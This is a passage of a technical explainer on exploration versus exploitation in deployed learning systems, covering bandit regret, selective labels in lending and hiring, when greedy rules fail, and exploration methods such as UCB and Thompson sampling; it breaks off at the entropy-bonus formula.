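# Exploration and exploitation in deployed learning systems: the dangers of exploring too little and too much

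## What exploring and exploiting mean for a system in use

The exploration–exploitation trade-off arises whenever someone must keep choosing among options without knowing how good they are. *Exploitation* means choosing the option that looks best on present evidence, while *exploration* means choosing an option at least partly to learn from its outcome. The two conflict because, in many settings, the only way to learn how well an option works is to try it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor choosing treatments. The doctor sees how each patient responds to the treatment given, but not how that patient would have responded to a different one.

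The trade-off affects the public when it arises in a *deployed learning system*. This is a system in real use whose earlier outcomes shape its later decisions, because it either updates continuously or its operators retrain it from time to time. Software that picks headlines, approves loans, ranks job applicants or steers cars can work this way. Each decision affects someone and also adds a record to the data used for later decisions.

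### Reinforcement learning and its simpler cases

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error. The software making the choices is called the *agent*. It observes a *state*, the situation it is in. It then takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. Next it faces a new state, which may depend on the action it just took. The rule that turns what the agent observes into an action is its *policy*, and the agent learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward. The agent gets a score only for the action it took, and nobody tells it which action was correct.

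*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) includes the example of a news website that picks a headline to show each reader, who either clicks or doesn't. The headline is the action, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The state might include what the reader has seen during the week, which makes full reinforcement learning hard. A lurid headline may win a click on Monday but put the reader off by Friday, so the software has to trace the later loss back to the earlier choice.

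The *bandit problem* is simpler because it assumes that today's choice of headline has no effect on who visits tomorrow or what they will click. The site has a fixed set of headlines, called *arms*, each with its own unknown click rate, and it learns only whether the reader clicked the one it showed. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently. A *greedy rule* always shows the headline with the best record so far, so it only exploits.

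A *contextual bandit* is a more realistic model. The site has some information about the reader, such as their location, before it chooses a headline, so it can learn that a football headline does well in one city and badly in another. The goal is a good policy for matching headlines to readers, since the best headline may differ from reader to reader. Lending and hiring fit this model fairly well, with the loan application or the résumé as the context.

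The difference between these problems matters in practice. Foster and Rakhlin consider the theory of exploration essentially complete for problems where each round is a single decision, at least for the worst-case questions they ask. For problems that unfold over many steps, they write that it remains unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, and in which domains.

The problem came out of medicine and statistics. Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, developed ways to plan further research using small samples of patients on different treatments. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, gave the problem a simple general form. A player has two coins of unknown bias, wins a dollar for every head, and must decide which coin to toss next to win the most money overall.

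### Regret

A raw count of clicks is a poor measure of how well a policy chose, because some sets of headlines are simply better than others. The usual measure is *regret*, the reward lost by not having taken the best action every time. Slivkins defines it as

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $a_t$ is the arm chosen in round $t$, $\mu(a)$ is the average reward of arm $a$, and $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm.

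Suppose headline A gets clicks from 5% of the readers who see it and headline B from 3%, and 10,000 readers visit the site. Showing A to everyone would bring 500 clicks on average. If the site shows A to 6,000 readers and B to 4,000, it can expect 300 + 120 = 420 clicks, which is 80 fewer, so its regret is 80 clicks.

Robbins had already worked with a forerunner of this quantity, the average loss per toss from not knowing which coin is better. Someone who picks a coin at random and sticks with it can lose as much as 50 cents a toss on average. Someone who keeps the same coin after a head and switches after a tail loses at most about 17 cents a toss over a long run. Even this crude response to evidence greatly reduces the largest possible average loss, though it never brings the loss down to zero. Robbins also showed that some other rules do make the average loss per toss shrink to zero.

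An operator cannot calculate regret from a real system's logs, because it depends on $\mu^*$, which nobody knows outside a simulation. Regret also adds everyone's losses into one total, so eighty clicks lost in deliberate trials of B count the same as eighty lost because the site wrongly gave up on A. The total is useful for comparing policies, but it does not show which readers were worse off.

### When a predictor picks its own training data

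Many institutions would say they do no reinforcement learning, even though their models affect the data they later train on. A bank, for example, fits a model to past loans, uses it to predict who will repay, approves applicants who score above a cut-off, and retrains every few months on the latest records. This resembles ordinary supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known answers, but the bank's first model determined which loans would be in its second dataset. In classical supervised learning, as Foster and Rakhlin point out, the learner does not control how the dataset is collected.

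*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes this loop. The lender puts a model into use. When an applicant arrives, the lender computes a score from the features it can see and approves the applicant if the score reaches a threshold. The lender observes whether the applicant repays only after approval. Then it retrains the model, and the loop starts again. In bandit terms, the application is the context, approving and rejecting are the two arms, and the threshold is the policy. The lender is following a greedy rule, because it approves only applicants who look good enough.

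The same paper includes a small proof of how badly this can go. In its example, every applicant would repay. A feature has the value −1 for nine tenths of them and +1 for the rest. The model multiplies the feature by a weight that cannot go below zero, and approves anyone whose result is zero or more. With any positive weight, it approves only the +1 applicants. They all repay, so retraining pushes the weight up to its maximum. If the bank had seen everyone's outcomes, retraining would have brought the weight to zero, and the model would have approved everyone. Instead, the model keeps rejecting nine in ten good borrowers, while the bank's records show that every loan was repaid.

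The example is deliberately contrived, in that the model cannot express that −1 applicants might be the better risk. It proves that retraining contains no safeguard against this outcome, but does not show how often real lenders end up there. Valdrighi and colleagues are mainly interested in populations that respond to the model, for instance applicants who alter their applications to get approved, but it is still uncomfortable that the failure occurs even when the population never changes.

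The bank's problem is called *one-sided feedback*, or the selective labels problem, because outcomes appear only for the people or cases selected. This is a harder problem than the news site's, since the site learns something from whichever headline it shows, while the lender learns about repayment only when it approves a loan. Another of Slivkins's examples, an investor who buys one stock each morning, is at the opposite extreme. The investor has no need to explore, because by evening they can look up how every other stock moved.

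| Decision-maker | Mistake that shows up in the records | Mistake that never does | The missing outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Approved borrower defaults | Rejected applicant would have repaid | Never comes about |
| Employer | New hire does badly | Rejected applicant would have done well | Never comes about |
| Judge setting bail | Released defendant misses court or reoffends | Detained defendant would have appeared and not reoffended | Never comes about |
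| Clinic ordering tests | Tested patient turns out to be healthy | Untested patient has the disease | Exists, but hidden |

The last column uses a distinction from *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) between outcomes that exist for everyone but stay hidden and outcomes that occur only after acceptance. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a later test elsewhere could show which. A loan that was never made has no repayment record, and the best available substitute might be the applicant's record with another lender, on different terms.

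The bank also can't detect the problem by testing its model on its own customers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports earlier research showing that evaluating lending algorithms on approved applicants systematically misstates how accurate and fair they are for all applicants. The bank can still calculate what share of each group it approves, since that doesn't require repayment data, but it can't use that share to determine how many of the people it rejected would have repaid.

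### Three arrangements that get confused

Whether a system learns and whether it explores on the public are separate questions, and both depend on when the learning happens.

Some systems learn only before release. Developers train a policy in simulation or on stored records, and its behaviour then stays the same until somebody ships a new version. Such a system does not explore on its users, because it does not learn from what happens to them and so has no reason to choose an action for the information it would yield. It therefore falls outside the definition of a deployed learning system. If the developers ran trials on patients or on public roads before release, however, they had already explored on real people. The stored records may also carry one-sided feedback from somebody else's decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* gives the example of bail,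 where past detentions hide the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are meant to predict.

The bank uses periodic retraining on live data. The model stays fixed for weeks or months, and then the operators retrain it on the data collected in the meantime. On any given day it looks the same as a frozen system, which is probably why people overlook the feedback loop. It does not explore on real people unless the operators build that in, for example by approving a small random share of applicants from below the cut-off.

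The random choices have to include people or cases that the model would reject. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) makes this point about a predictor that decides which interactions an AI system carries out. If the choice is randomized only among candidates above the cut-off, those below it have no chance of being selected. The paper proposes either mixing in random choices from the whole pool or auditing a random sample of the suppressed candidates, at a known rate that does not depend on the predictor's scores.

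A system that learns continuously in use updates after each outcome or soon afterwards. Bandit algorithms are well suited to this setting. Most of them explore by design, and when they run on a live service they explore on its customers. Foster and Rakhlin list Uber, the payments company Adyen and the travel company Expedia among the documented users of one family of contextual bandit methods. But a system can update frequently without exploring. A news site that recalculates its click rates every second and always shows the item with the highest rate is still following a greedy rule.

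### Too little and too much

With too little exploration, an early mistake can last indefinitely. Suppose headline A, the better one, gets no clicks from its first twenty readers. At a 5% click rate, that happens more than a third of the time. If B gets one click from its first twenty, a greedy site will show B from then on. B's average can never fall to zero, so A never gets another reader, and the site loses 200 clicks for every 10,000 visits. This is *lock-in*, a state in which a mistaken estimate persists because it prevents the collection of the data that would correct it. Overestimates tend to get corrected, because a site that overrates B will show B and see how it performs. The errors that persist are therefore mostly underestimates, and when the options are people, the system keeps underrating some of them. An employer whose software screens out everyone from a certain college will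 not discover from its own hiring records that it was wrong about them.

Too much exploration causes losses while adding little or no knowledge. If the site goes on showing a random headline to a tenth of its readers long after it is clear that A is better, 500 of every 10,000 still get B, and the site loses ten clicks. Foster and Rakhlin criticize the simplest random method for this, because it keeps trying every option at the same rate even when a little evidence would be enough to rule out the worst ones. Some exploration is easy to justify for headlines, since losing ten clicks guards against losing 200. If the two headlines were two drugs, the 500 would be patients receiving the inferior treatment when their doctors already knew which was better. The arithmetic also assumes that no single trial can do much harm. In Slivkins's basic model every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the worst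 possible choice loses one unit, and later rounds can make up for it. When a car tries an unfamiliar manoeuvre in traffic, the possible loss has no such limit, and the person it injures may never have agreed to be part of the trial.

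## Deciding whether a system needs to explore at all

Exploration sacrifices some reward, so it helps to know what happens without it. Suppose actions A and B succeed with probability 0.6 and 0.5, and the system tries each once before following a greedy rule. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, A fails and B succeeds. The system then never tries A again, just as the news site never went back to its better headline, and it loses an average of 0.1 successes in every later round. Over 10,000 rounds, this bad start loses about 1,000 successes when it happens, or about 200 averaged over all possible starts.

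The system can get stuck in other ways too. Both actions may fail at first, which also has probability 0.20. If the system breaks ties at random, it then keeps picking at random until one action succeeds, and chooses that action in every later round. That action is B with probability 5/11, which adds another 91 to the expected loss. The greedy rule's expected loss is therefore at least 290 successes, compared with 500 for tossing a coin in every round.

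More initial data lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes 2023 work proving that such failures still have a substantial probability even when the greedy rule starts with many samples of each arm.

### Decoys

In this example, results for B carry no information about A. Real options are often related, which can let a greedy rule find the better one without exploring. Suppose the operator knows that the two success rates add up to 1.1. If B succeeds half the time over a long run, the system can infer that A's rate is about 0.6 and switch to A.

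*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) identifies which kinds of prior knowledge have this effect. It represents the knowledge as a list of *reward functions* the operator considers possible, each assigning an average reward to every arm. The greedy rule finds the function that best fits the data so far, then plays the arm with the highest average reward under that function.

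The problem is what they call a *decoy*, a false reward function that gives the correct value for its own best arm, although that arm is really suboptimal. In the example, the truth is (0.6, 0.5), and (0.4, 0.5) is a decoy because it ranks B first and gives B's correct rate. A system that believes the decoy plays only B, which succeeds half the time as predicted, so the system never collects a result that contradicts its belief. Knowing that the true rates add up to 1.1 rules out this decoy, whose rates add up to 0.9.

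A problem is *self-identifiable* if the list contains no decoy. Put another way, learning the exact average of any suboptimal arm is enough to establish that it is suboptimal. Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy rule succeeds under this condition and fails without it. With self-identifiability, whatever the starting data,

$$\mathbb{E}[R(t)] \le T_0 + \left(\frac{K}{\Gamma}\right)^2 O(\log t)$$

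where $T_0$ is the number of initial trials, $K$ is the number of arms, and $\Gamma$ is the smallest non-zero difference, on any arm, between the true function and another function on the list. Logarithmic growth is very slow: going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million only doubles $\log t$. If there is a decoy and the system starts with one sample of each arm, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R(t)] \ge (t - T_0)\, p\, g$$

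where $p$ is the probability of getting stuck on the decoy's arm for ever and $g$ is the reward lost each time the system plays it. This regret is linear, so it keeps growing at the same rate however long the system runs. Putting in $p = 0.20$ and $g = 0.1$ gives the 200 lost successes from before.

The first half holds because the observed average of any suboptimal arm that the system keeps playing approaches the arm's true value. After enough plays, any function that is wrong about this arm fits the data worse than the true function. The remaining candidates all have the correct value for the arm, and by self-identifiability they all rank some other arm higher, so the greedy rule stops playing it. The second half requires two unlucky events. The initial samples from the other arms must land near the decoy's values, and the running average of the decoy's arm must stay near its true mean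 from then on. These events are independent because they concern different arms, and each has positive probability. When both happen, the decoy remains the best-fitting function forever.

"Some positive probability" may be very small. The proof guarantees only that $p$ is at least $e^{-O(K/\Gamma^2)}$, and with two arms and a $\Gamma$ of 0.1 the exponent is some multiple of 200. The coin-like example above gets stuck at least 29% of the time, so the guarantee can be far too low to predict how often a system will get stuck, though the theorem still helps identify where that could happen. The main theorem also requires a finite list that includes the true function. For infinite lists, Slivkins and colleagues have a partial result that leaves some borderline cases undecided.

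Under self-identifiability, any algorithm achieves sublinear regret as long as it stops playing arms that the data have already shown to be suboptimal, so the greedy rule's success owes little to being greedy. Self-identifiability is also rare when every round presents the same choice. Slivkins and colleagues check bandits whose rewards follow a linear function, a polynomial or merely a smooth curve, and find decoys for almost every instance.

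### When varied cases do the exploring

Greedy rules are more likely to work well when the cases differ. Suppose a clinic has two drugs and records one feature of each patient, $x$, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each drug's benefit is $x$ times an unknown number specific to that drug. If the clinic's estimate of this number is higher for drug A, the greedy rule gives A to patients with positive $x$ and B to patients with negative $x$. If the estimate is higher for B, the assignments are reversed. Either way, about half the patients get each drug, so the clinic keeps learning about both without giving anyone the drug that looks worse for them.

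Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, turn this into a general condition called *covariate diversity*. If $X$ is the vector of a patient's features, they require a constant $\lambda_0 > 0$ such that

$$\lambda_{\min}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[XX^\top \mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\right]\right) \ge \lambda_0 \quad \text{for every vector } u$$

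The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, measures how spread out the cases are in the direction where they are least spread out. The condition requires that when any flat boundary through the origin splits the population in two, the patients on each side still differ in every direction. The greedy rule divides patients between the drugs along such a boundary, so each drug keeps going to a varied set of patients, however wrong the current estimates are. With two arms and a further standard condition on cases near the true dividing line, Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy rule's regret grows only logarithmically, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve.

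The condition is demanding, though. It rules out an intercept, the constant term that would let one drug be better for everybody. If the clinic's model has an intercept, a few bad early results can make drug B look worse at every value of $x$, and then nobody gets it. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* that the condition also implies each action is the best one for a constant fraction of cases. An operator who isn't sure whether a drug helps anyone can't assume that. Without the condition, Bastani and colleagues can show only that the greedy rule finds the right policy with some probability. Their lower bound on that probability rises with more initial samples, less noise, fewer arms and bigger differences between the arms.

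*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) assumes less variety. An adversary chooses the features of every option in every round, and then a little random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added. If a single formula scores all the options, the greedy rule needs no initial data and its regret is at most about $\sqrt{Td}/\sigma^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. Halving the noise quadruples this bound. If each option has its own formula, as each drug might, the greedy rule needs some observations of every option before it starts. The number required doesn't grow with $T$, but with too few, regret can grow linearly with $T$. Separate formulas need this initial data because each one improves only when the system picks its option, whereas every choice improves a shared formula.

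Raghavan and colleagues get a stronger result for the shared formula. They average regret over a prior distribution of possible worlds and let the greedy rule update in batches. Its regret is then at most about $T^{1/3}$ and within logarithmic factors of the lowest any algorithm could achieve.

This variety helps only if it produces data about the part of the model that is in doubt. Suppose a site chooses among several articles and one video. Topic and length describe the articles, while the video has a feature that no article shares. However much readers and articles vary, clicks on articles will never reveal anything about the video's feature. Slivkins and colleagues construct a decoy of this kind, which is right about every shared feature but has the wrong sign on the unshared one. The problem arises when contexts are *low-dimensional*, meaning that the data from the options the system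 chooses span fewer dimensions than the model has. The bank in the earlier retraining example had a similar problem, since every applicant it approved had the same feature value.

A flexible model loses the protection for a different reason. A linear model fitted to half the patients also makes a prediction for the other half, and that prediction is good if the true relationship is linear. Slivkins and colleagues contrast linear models with *Lipschitz* models, which assume only that similar cases have similar outcomes. Under that assumption, data on some cases reveals little about very different ones. A false belief about one kind of case can therefore persist however much data the system collects on others, and almost every instance has a decoy. Neural networks are probably closer to Lipschitz models than to linear ones, so their operators shouldn't count on a varied public to replace deliberate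 exploration.

An operator who can't tell in advance whether the cases are varied enough can monitor them. Bastani and colleagues propose *Greedy-First*, which starts greedy and keeps checking the spread of cases that each arm has received. If the spread for any arm grows too slowly, the system switches to an algorithm that explores. This also happens when an arm is worse for everyone, so switching doesn't prove that the greedy rule has made a mistake. They suggest that the operator could decide at that point whether to try the neglected arm on some random cases or to drop it.

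### Greedy rules on real data

In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) compared greedy and exploring methods on 533 datasets, including medical, text and sensor data. Nearly all were ordinary classification datasets, in which every case comes with its correct label. To imitate a bandit problem, the researchers showed each method a case, let it pick a label, and revealed only whether that label was right. They scored each method on its average loss over the whole run, so exploring counted against a method whenever it led to a wrong answer.

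For each alternative, the table gives the number of datasets on which the greedy rule did significantly better minus the number on which it did significantly worse. RegCB picks the action whose loss could plausibly be lowest. Cover-NU randomizes among actions recommended by a varied set of good policies. In a small share of rounds, ε-greedy picks at random among all actions.

| Conditions | Against RegCB | Against Cover-NU | Against ε-greedy |
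|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, right = −1 and wrong = 0 (330 datasets) | −7 | +10 | +54 |
| Fixed settings, right = 0 and wrong = 1 (330 datasets) | −64 | −17 | +52 |
| Settings tuned per dataset, −1 and 0 (530 datasets) | −30 | −93 | +58 |
| Settings tuned per dataset, 0 and 1 (530 datasets) | −124 | −150 | +5 |

The greedy rule does impressively well in the first row for a method that never explores on purpose. The second row differs only in how the software records a correct answer, yet there the greedy rule falls well behind. It does worst in the last row. Tuning each method separately for each dataset favours methods with more settings, and a live system can't be tuned that way in advance, so the top two rows are closer to practice. In a later comparison on datasets from the same public collection, *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*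 (2020) reports more losses than wins for the greedy rule against each of six other methods.

Bastani and colleagues call the Bietti study strong empirical validation of their theory. That seems generous, because classification data suit a greedy rule unusually well. Each label is correct for some of the cases, which is close to assuming that every action is best for somebody. And 404 of the datasets have only two labels, so a wrong answer reveals the right one. The methods fitted a separate model to each label and made no direct use of this, but lending is still very different from the test, because rejecting an applicant reveals nothing about whether they would have repaid. The scores also don't count the benefit of the records that randomized choices produce, which an operator can later use to evaluate other policies.

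The ε-greedy column is probably the most useful for a practitioner. Crude random exploration did worse than no deliberate exploration in all four rows, so even if a system needs to explore, a given method of exploring may not improve it.

### Whether exploration is worth having

The most important question is whether the system gets data on the outcomes of options it rejects. If it does, as the investor does for stocks they didn't buy, it doesn't need to explore, and the other questions are unnecessary.

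The number of future decisions matters too, because the loss from lock-in grows with every round, whereas most of the cost of learning comes early. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, split regret into these two parts. They study a greedy rule that can credit each arm with some imaginary successes. In the simplest version, an arm with $S$ successes in $N$ trials gets the score $(S + \alpha)/N$. The credit $\alpha$ helps a good arm survive an unlucky start, and its effect fades as real trials accumulate. It works as an *exploration bonus*, an amount added to an option's estimated value because the estimate is uncertain. For two arms with success rates $p_1 > p_2$, their calculation implies that the credit is worth having only if the number of rounds exceeds

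$$T^* = \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For rates of 0.6 and 0.5, this is 24 rounds. For 0.60 and 0.59 it is 2,400, because confusing two nearly equal arms does little harm. Over 10,000 rounds with rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the best credit is about seven imaginary successes, and the formula gives an expected loss of between eight and nine successes, compared with at least 290 for the plain greedy rule. The formula is an approximation that works best for large credits, and it uses success rates that the operator doesn't know, so only the rough sizes of these figures are meaningful. Still, a system that will make thousands of decisions can usually use a few dozen of them as trials, if the trials are harmless.

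There is more reason to explore when the world changes, although what the system learns also goes out of date sooner. Suppose the system has correctly settled on A, and halfway through the 10,000 rounds B's success rate rises to 0.7. A greedy rule would detect a decline in A, because it is still trying A, but it may never detect the improvement in B, which would mean 500 fewer successes. The theorems above don't cover this case because they all assume that the relation between actions and rewards stays fixed. Bietti and colleagues name the same restriction as a key limitation of their experiments.

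The decision to explore also depends on whether a trial can be undone. A news site can take down a bad headline within minutes, but other trials do lasting harm. Bastani and colleagues give the example of an ill-judged advertisement that loses a customer permanently, and Kannan and colleagues give the example of releasing a prisoner whom the model rates as a high risk for violent crime. If a trial can't be undone, a favourable expected total isn't enough to justify it, because whoever is harmed gets nothing from the better decisions that come later.

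The same information may also be available with less effort. Exploration in a live system takes engineering work and, as Raghavan and colleagues note, support from management. Old records, a simulator or a one-off pilot with volunteers may provide enough to start with. Kannan and colleagues give some support for this with their finding that, if the cases are varied, the number of initial observations needed per option doesn't depend on how long the system will run. A single study could then replace permanent exploration, at least until conditions change.

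### A battery that should not explore

A company that runs a small battery on the electricity grid, buying power when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive, can learn without exploring. If it bought one megawatt-hour yesterday at \$40, sold it at \$90 and paid \$2 in fees on each trade, it made \$46. The price record shows that buying at \$30 in the night and selling at \$110 in the evening would have made \$76. The company can work this out without having made those trades, because its trades are too small to move the price and it knows how its battery and fees work. Each day's prices let it score every possible trading plan, so trading differently just to learn something would lose money and add no information.

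In *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analyse problems like this, where the only unknown is an outside process, such as prices or demand, that the system observes but can't influence. They prove that a greedy method, which never explores, has regret that grows only with the square root of the number of episodes. In their simulations of a storage system that trades at market prices, the greedy method consistently beat a version that explored.

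The conclusion depends on the company knowing what its actions do. It does not apply to a battery large enough to move the market price, or to one that wears out at an unknown rate. Liang and colleagues prove that if either the reward rule or the effect of actions is unknown, every purely exploiting method has linear regret on some problem. The conclusion does apply to ordering stock for a shop, another of their examples, as long as the shop observes demand. But a shop that sells out learns only that demand was at least as high as its stock, so it may have to over-order now and then to find out how many customers it is turning away.

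## Choosing how to explore and how much

An operator whose system needs to explore must choose a rule for exploring and how much to explore. Most examples below use the same two actions as before. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, so choosing B instead of A loses 0.1 successes on average.

### Explore-then-commit

*Explore-then-commit* tries every action $N$ times, then uses the one with the best average in all remaining rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, 25 trials of each action are too few, because the rule then picks B about 24% of the time. The expected loss is about 240 successes, not far below the greedy rule's 290. With 275 trials each, the expected loss falls to about 36. With 1,000 each, the rule almost never picks the wrong action, but the 1,000 trials of B lose 100 successes.

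The best $N$ depends on how much the actions' success rates differ, which the operator is trying to find out. For two actions, Slivkins gives a setting that doesn't require knowing this difference, $N = T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Here each action gets about 970 trials and the loss is about 97, but the setting guarantees that expected regret grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$, whatever the success rates are.

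A trial period with a fixed end is easy to explain and supervise. After it ends, though, the system ignores any evidence that might change its choice. It will keep using a worse option that looked better because of unlucky trials, or an option that was better during the trials but has since become worse.

### Epsilon-greedy

*Epsilon-greedy* picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the action with the best average so far. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes it as a simple and popular heuristic. If $\varepsilon$ stays at 5% for a million rounds, the system makes 50,000 random choices. Half of them are B, which loses 2,500 successes. Nearly all of that loss occurs after there is enough data to show that A is better.

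With a smaller $\varepsilon$, the system loses fewer successes to exploration but learns more slowly. At 0.1%, an action that looks bad gets one trial in every 2,000 rounds, so collecting 275 trials of it takes 550,000 rounds. The usual compromise is to start high and reduce $\varepsilon$ over time. Slivkins gives the schedule $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/3}(K \log t)^{1/3}$ for $K$ actions, which has about the same guarantee as explore-then-commit. After a million rounds it still explores about 3% of the time, and for A and B it has lost roughly 2,200 successes, hardly better than the constant 5%. The schedule has to allow for differences much smaller than 0.1, and it doesn't adjust to the results.

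Epsilon-greedy also wastes trials on actions that are almost certainly inferior. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 trials, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. The second action is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third could easily be better. Epsilon-greedy still explores the second and third equally often, and it wastes more trials as the number of clearly inferior actions grows.

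### Upper confidence bounds

The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule scores each action by how good it could plausibly be, then picks the highest score. The best-known version, UCB1, tries every action once and from then on computes

$$\text{score} = \text{average reward} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

where $t$ is the number of rounds so far and $n$ is the number of times the system has tried that action. The square root is an exploration bonus. It shrinks as the action gets more trials, and it grows slowly while the action gets none, so the system never gives up on an action completely.

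Suppose that after 110 rounds A has had 100 trials and B only 10. The natural logarithm of 110 is 4.70.

| Action | Trials | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | √(9.40 / 100) = 0.31 | 0.91 |
| B | 10 | 0.50 | √(9.40 / 10) = 0.97 | 1.47 |

The system tries B, even though B has the worse record. B's score is higher than any possible success rate, so the bonus is large. If B keeps succeeding half the time, the system will choose it about 48 times in a row before it goes back to A.

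Slivkins shows why this can't go on for long. Suppose every average is within one bonus of the true rate, which is very likely. When the system picks B, B's score must be at least as high as A's, and A's score is at least A's true rate. But B's score is at most B's true rate plus two bonuses. So the true difference $\Delta$ between the actions is at most two bonuses, and rearranging gives

$$n_B \le \frac{8 \ln T}{\Delta^2}$$

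With a difference of 0.1 and a million rounds, the system tries B at most about 11,000 times and loses at most about 1,100 successes. The typical loss is much lower. Unlike explore-then-commit, UCB1 doesn't require the difference or the number of rounds in advance.

The setting to tune in UCB1 is the size of the bonus. Operators often reduce it because UCB1 seems to waste trials, but they can reduce it too much. In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk*, Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) write the bonus as $\sigma\sqrt{\eta \ln T / n}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards and $\eta$ controls the bonus's size. They show that if $\eta$ is very small, worst-case regret grows at least about as fast as $T^{1-2\eta}$, which is close to the linear growth of a greedy rule. UCB1 also extends to contextual problems, including résumé screening, which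 the section on hiring covers.

### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling*, introduced in Thompson's 1933 paper, uses a random draw instead of a bonus. The system keeps a probability distribution over each action's success rate. In each round it draws one rate from each distribution and picks the action with the highest draw. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the version for outcomes that are either success or failure. After an action has had $S$ successes and $F$ failures, the system draws its rate from $\text{Beta}(S+1, F+1)$. All rates are equally likely at first, and the distribution narrows as results come in.

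With the same data as before, A has 60 successes and 40 failures, so its draw comes from Beta(61, 41) and usually falls within 0.05 of 0.60. B has 5 successes and 5 failures, so its draw comes from Beta(6, 6), which is centred on 0.50 and nearly three times as wide. If the draws are 0.57 for A and 0.64 for B, the system picks B. If B then fails, its distribution becomes Beta(6, 7). On the original data, B has the higher draw about 26% of the time, whereas UCB1 always picks B.

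Thompson sampling chooses each action with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best one, given the data and the starting assumptions. In a three-action example, Russo and colleagues calculate that it picks the first action 82% of the time, the third 18%, and the second almost never. It therefore explores only the actions that could still plausibly be the best.

The starting distribution, or *prior*, is the main setting. For a new advertisement, Russo and colleagues suggest fitting it to the click rates of similar past advertisements. In their simulations with low click rates, this kind of prior led to less regret than one that treated all rates as equally likely. But a confident prior can also do damage. Their example, Beta(1, 100), has the same effect as having already seen 99 failures. If an operator gives such a prior to an unfamiliar option and a more favourable one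 to the usual choice, the system may rarely try the unfamiliar option, even if it is good.

### The least a good rule can lose

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that no generally reliable rule can keep its expected regret below a certain logarithmic rate. For success-or-failure outcomes, the *Lai–Robbins lower bound* is

$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[R(T)]}{\ln T} \ge \sum_{i:\, \Delta_i > 0} \frac{\Delta_i}{d(\mu_i, \mu^*)}, \qquad d(p, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

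where $\mu_i$ is the success rate of action $i$, $\mu^*$ is the best rate, and $\Delta_i$ is the difference between them. The quantity $d$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence an average trial gives that the rate is $p$ rather than $q$.

With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, each trial of B gives $d(0.5, 0.6) = 0.0204$ units of evidence that B is worse than A. Wrongly giving up on the better action could lose a number of successes proportional to the number of rounds, $T$, so the system has to keep the probability of that mistake to around $1/T$. This takes about $\ln T$ units of evidence, or $49 \ln T$ trials of B. Each trial loses 0.1 successes on average, so the unavoidable loss grows as about $4.9 \ln T$. At a million rounds that is roughly 68 successes, compared with 2,500 for the constant 5% of random choices.

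The bound covers only rules whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$, whatever the success rates are. As Fan and Glynn (2021) explain in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, this condition excludes rules that do very well in some cases and very badly in others. For example, a rule that always picks A has zero regret when A is best, but its regret grows in proportion to $T$ when A isn't.

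The bound is also asymptotic: it describes growth as $T$ tends to infinity and doesn't have to hold at any particular number of rounds. At 10,000 rounds, $4.9 \ln T$ is 45, yet the greedy rule with seven imaginary successes, from the previous section, lost only eight or nine. Its setting was chosen for these exact success rates and this number of rounds, and the rule would eventually do much worse than the bound.

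Thompson sampling reaches the bound in the long run. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, nobody proved that its regret was logarithmic until 2012, almost eighty years after Thompson proposed it.

### The entropy bonus

Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network as the policy. The network gives each action a probability, and training raises the probability of actions that led to high rewards. UCB1 and Thompson sampling in their simple forms need a count for each action, which is little use when a system almost never sees the same situation twice. Many developers therefore add a bonus for randomness to the training objective:

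$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] + \beta H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \ln \pi(a)$$

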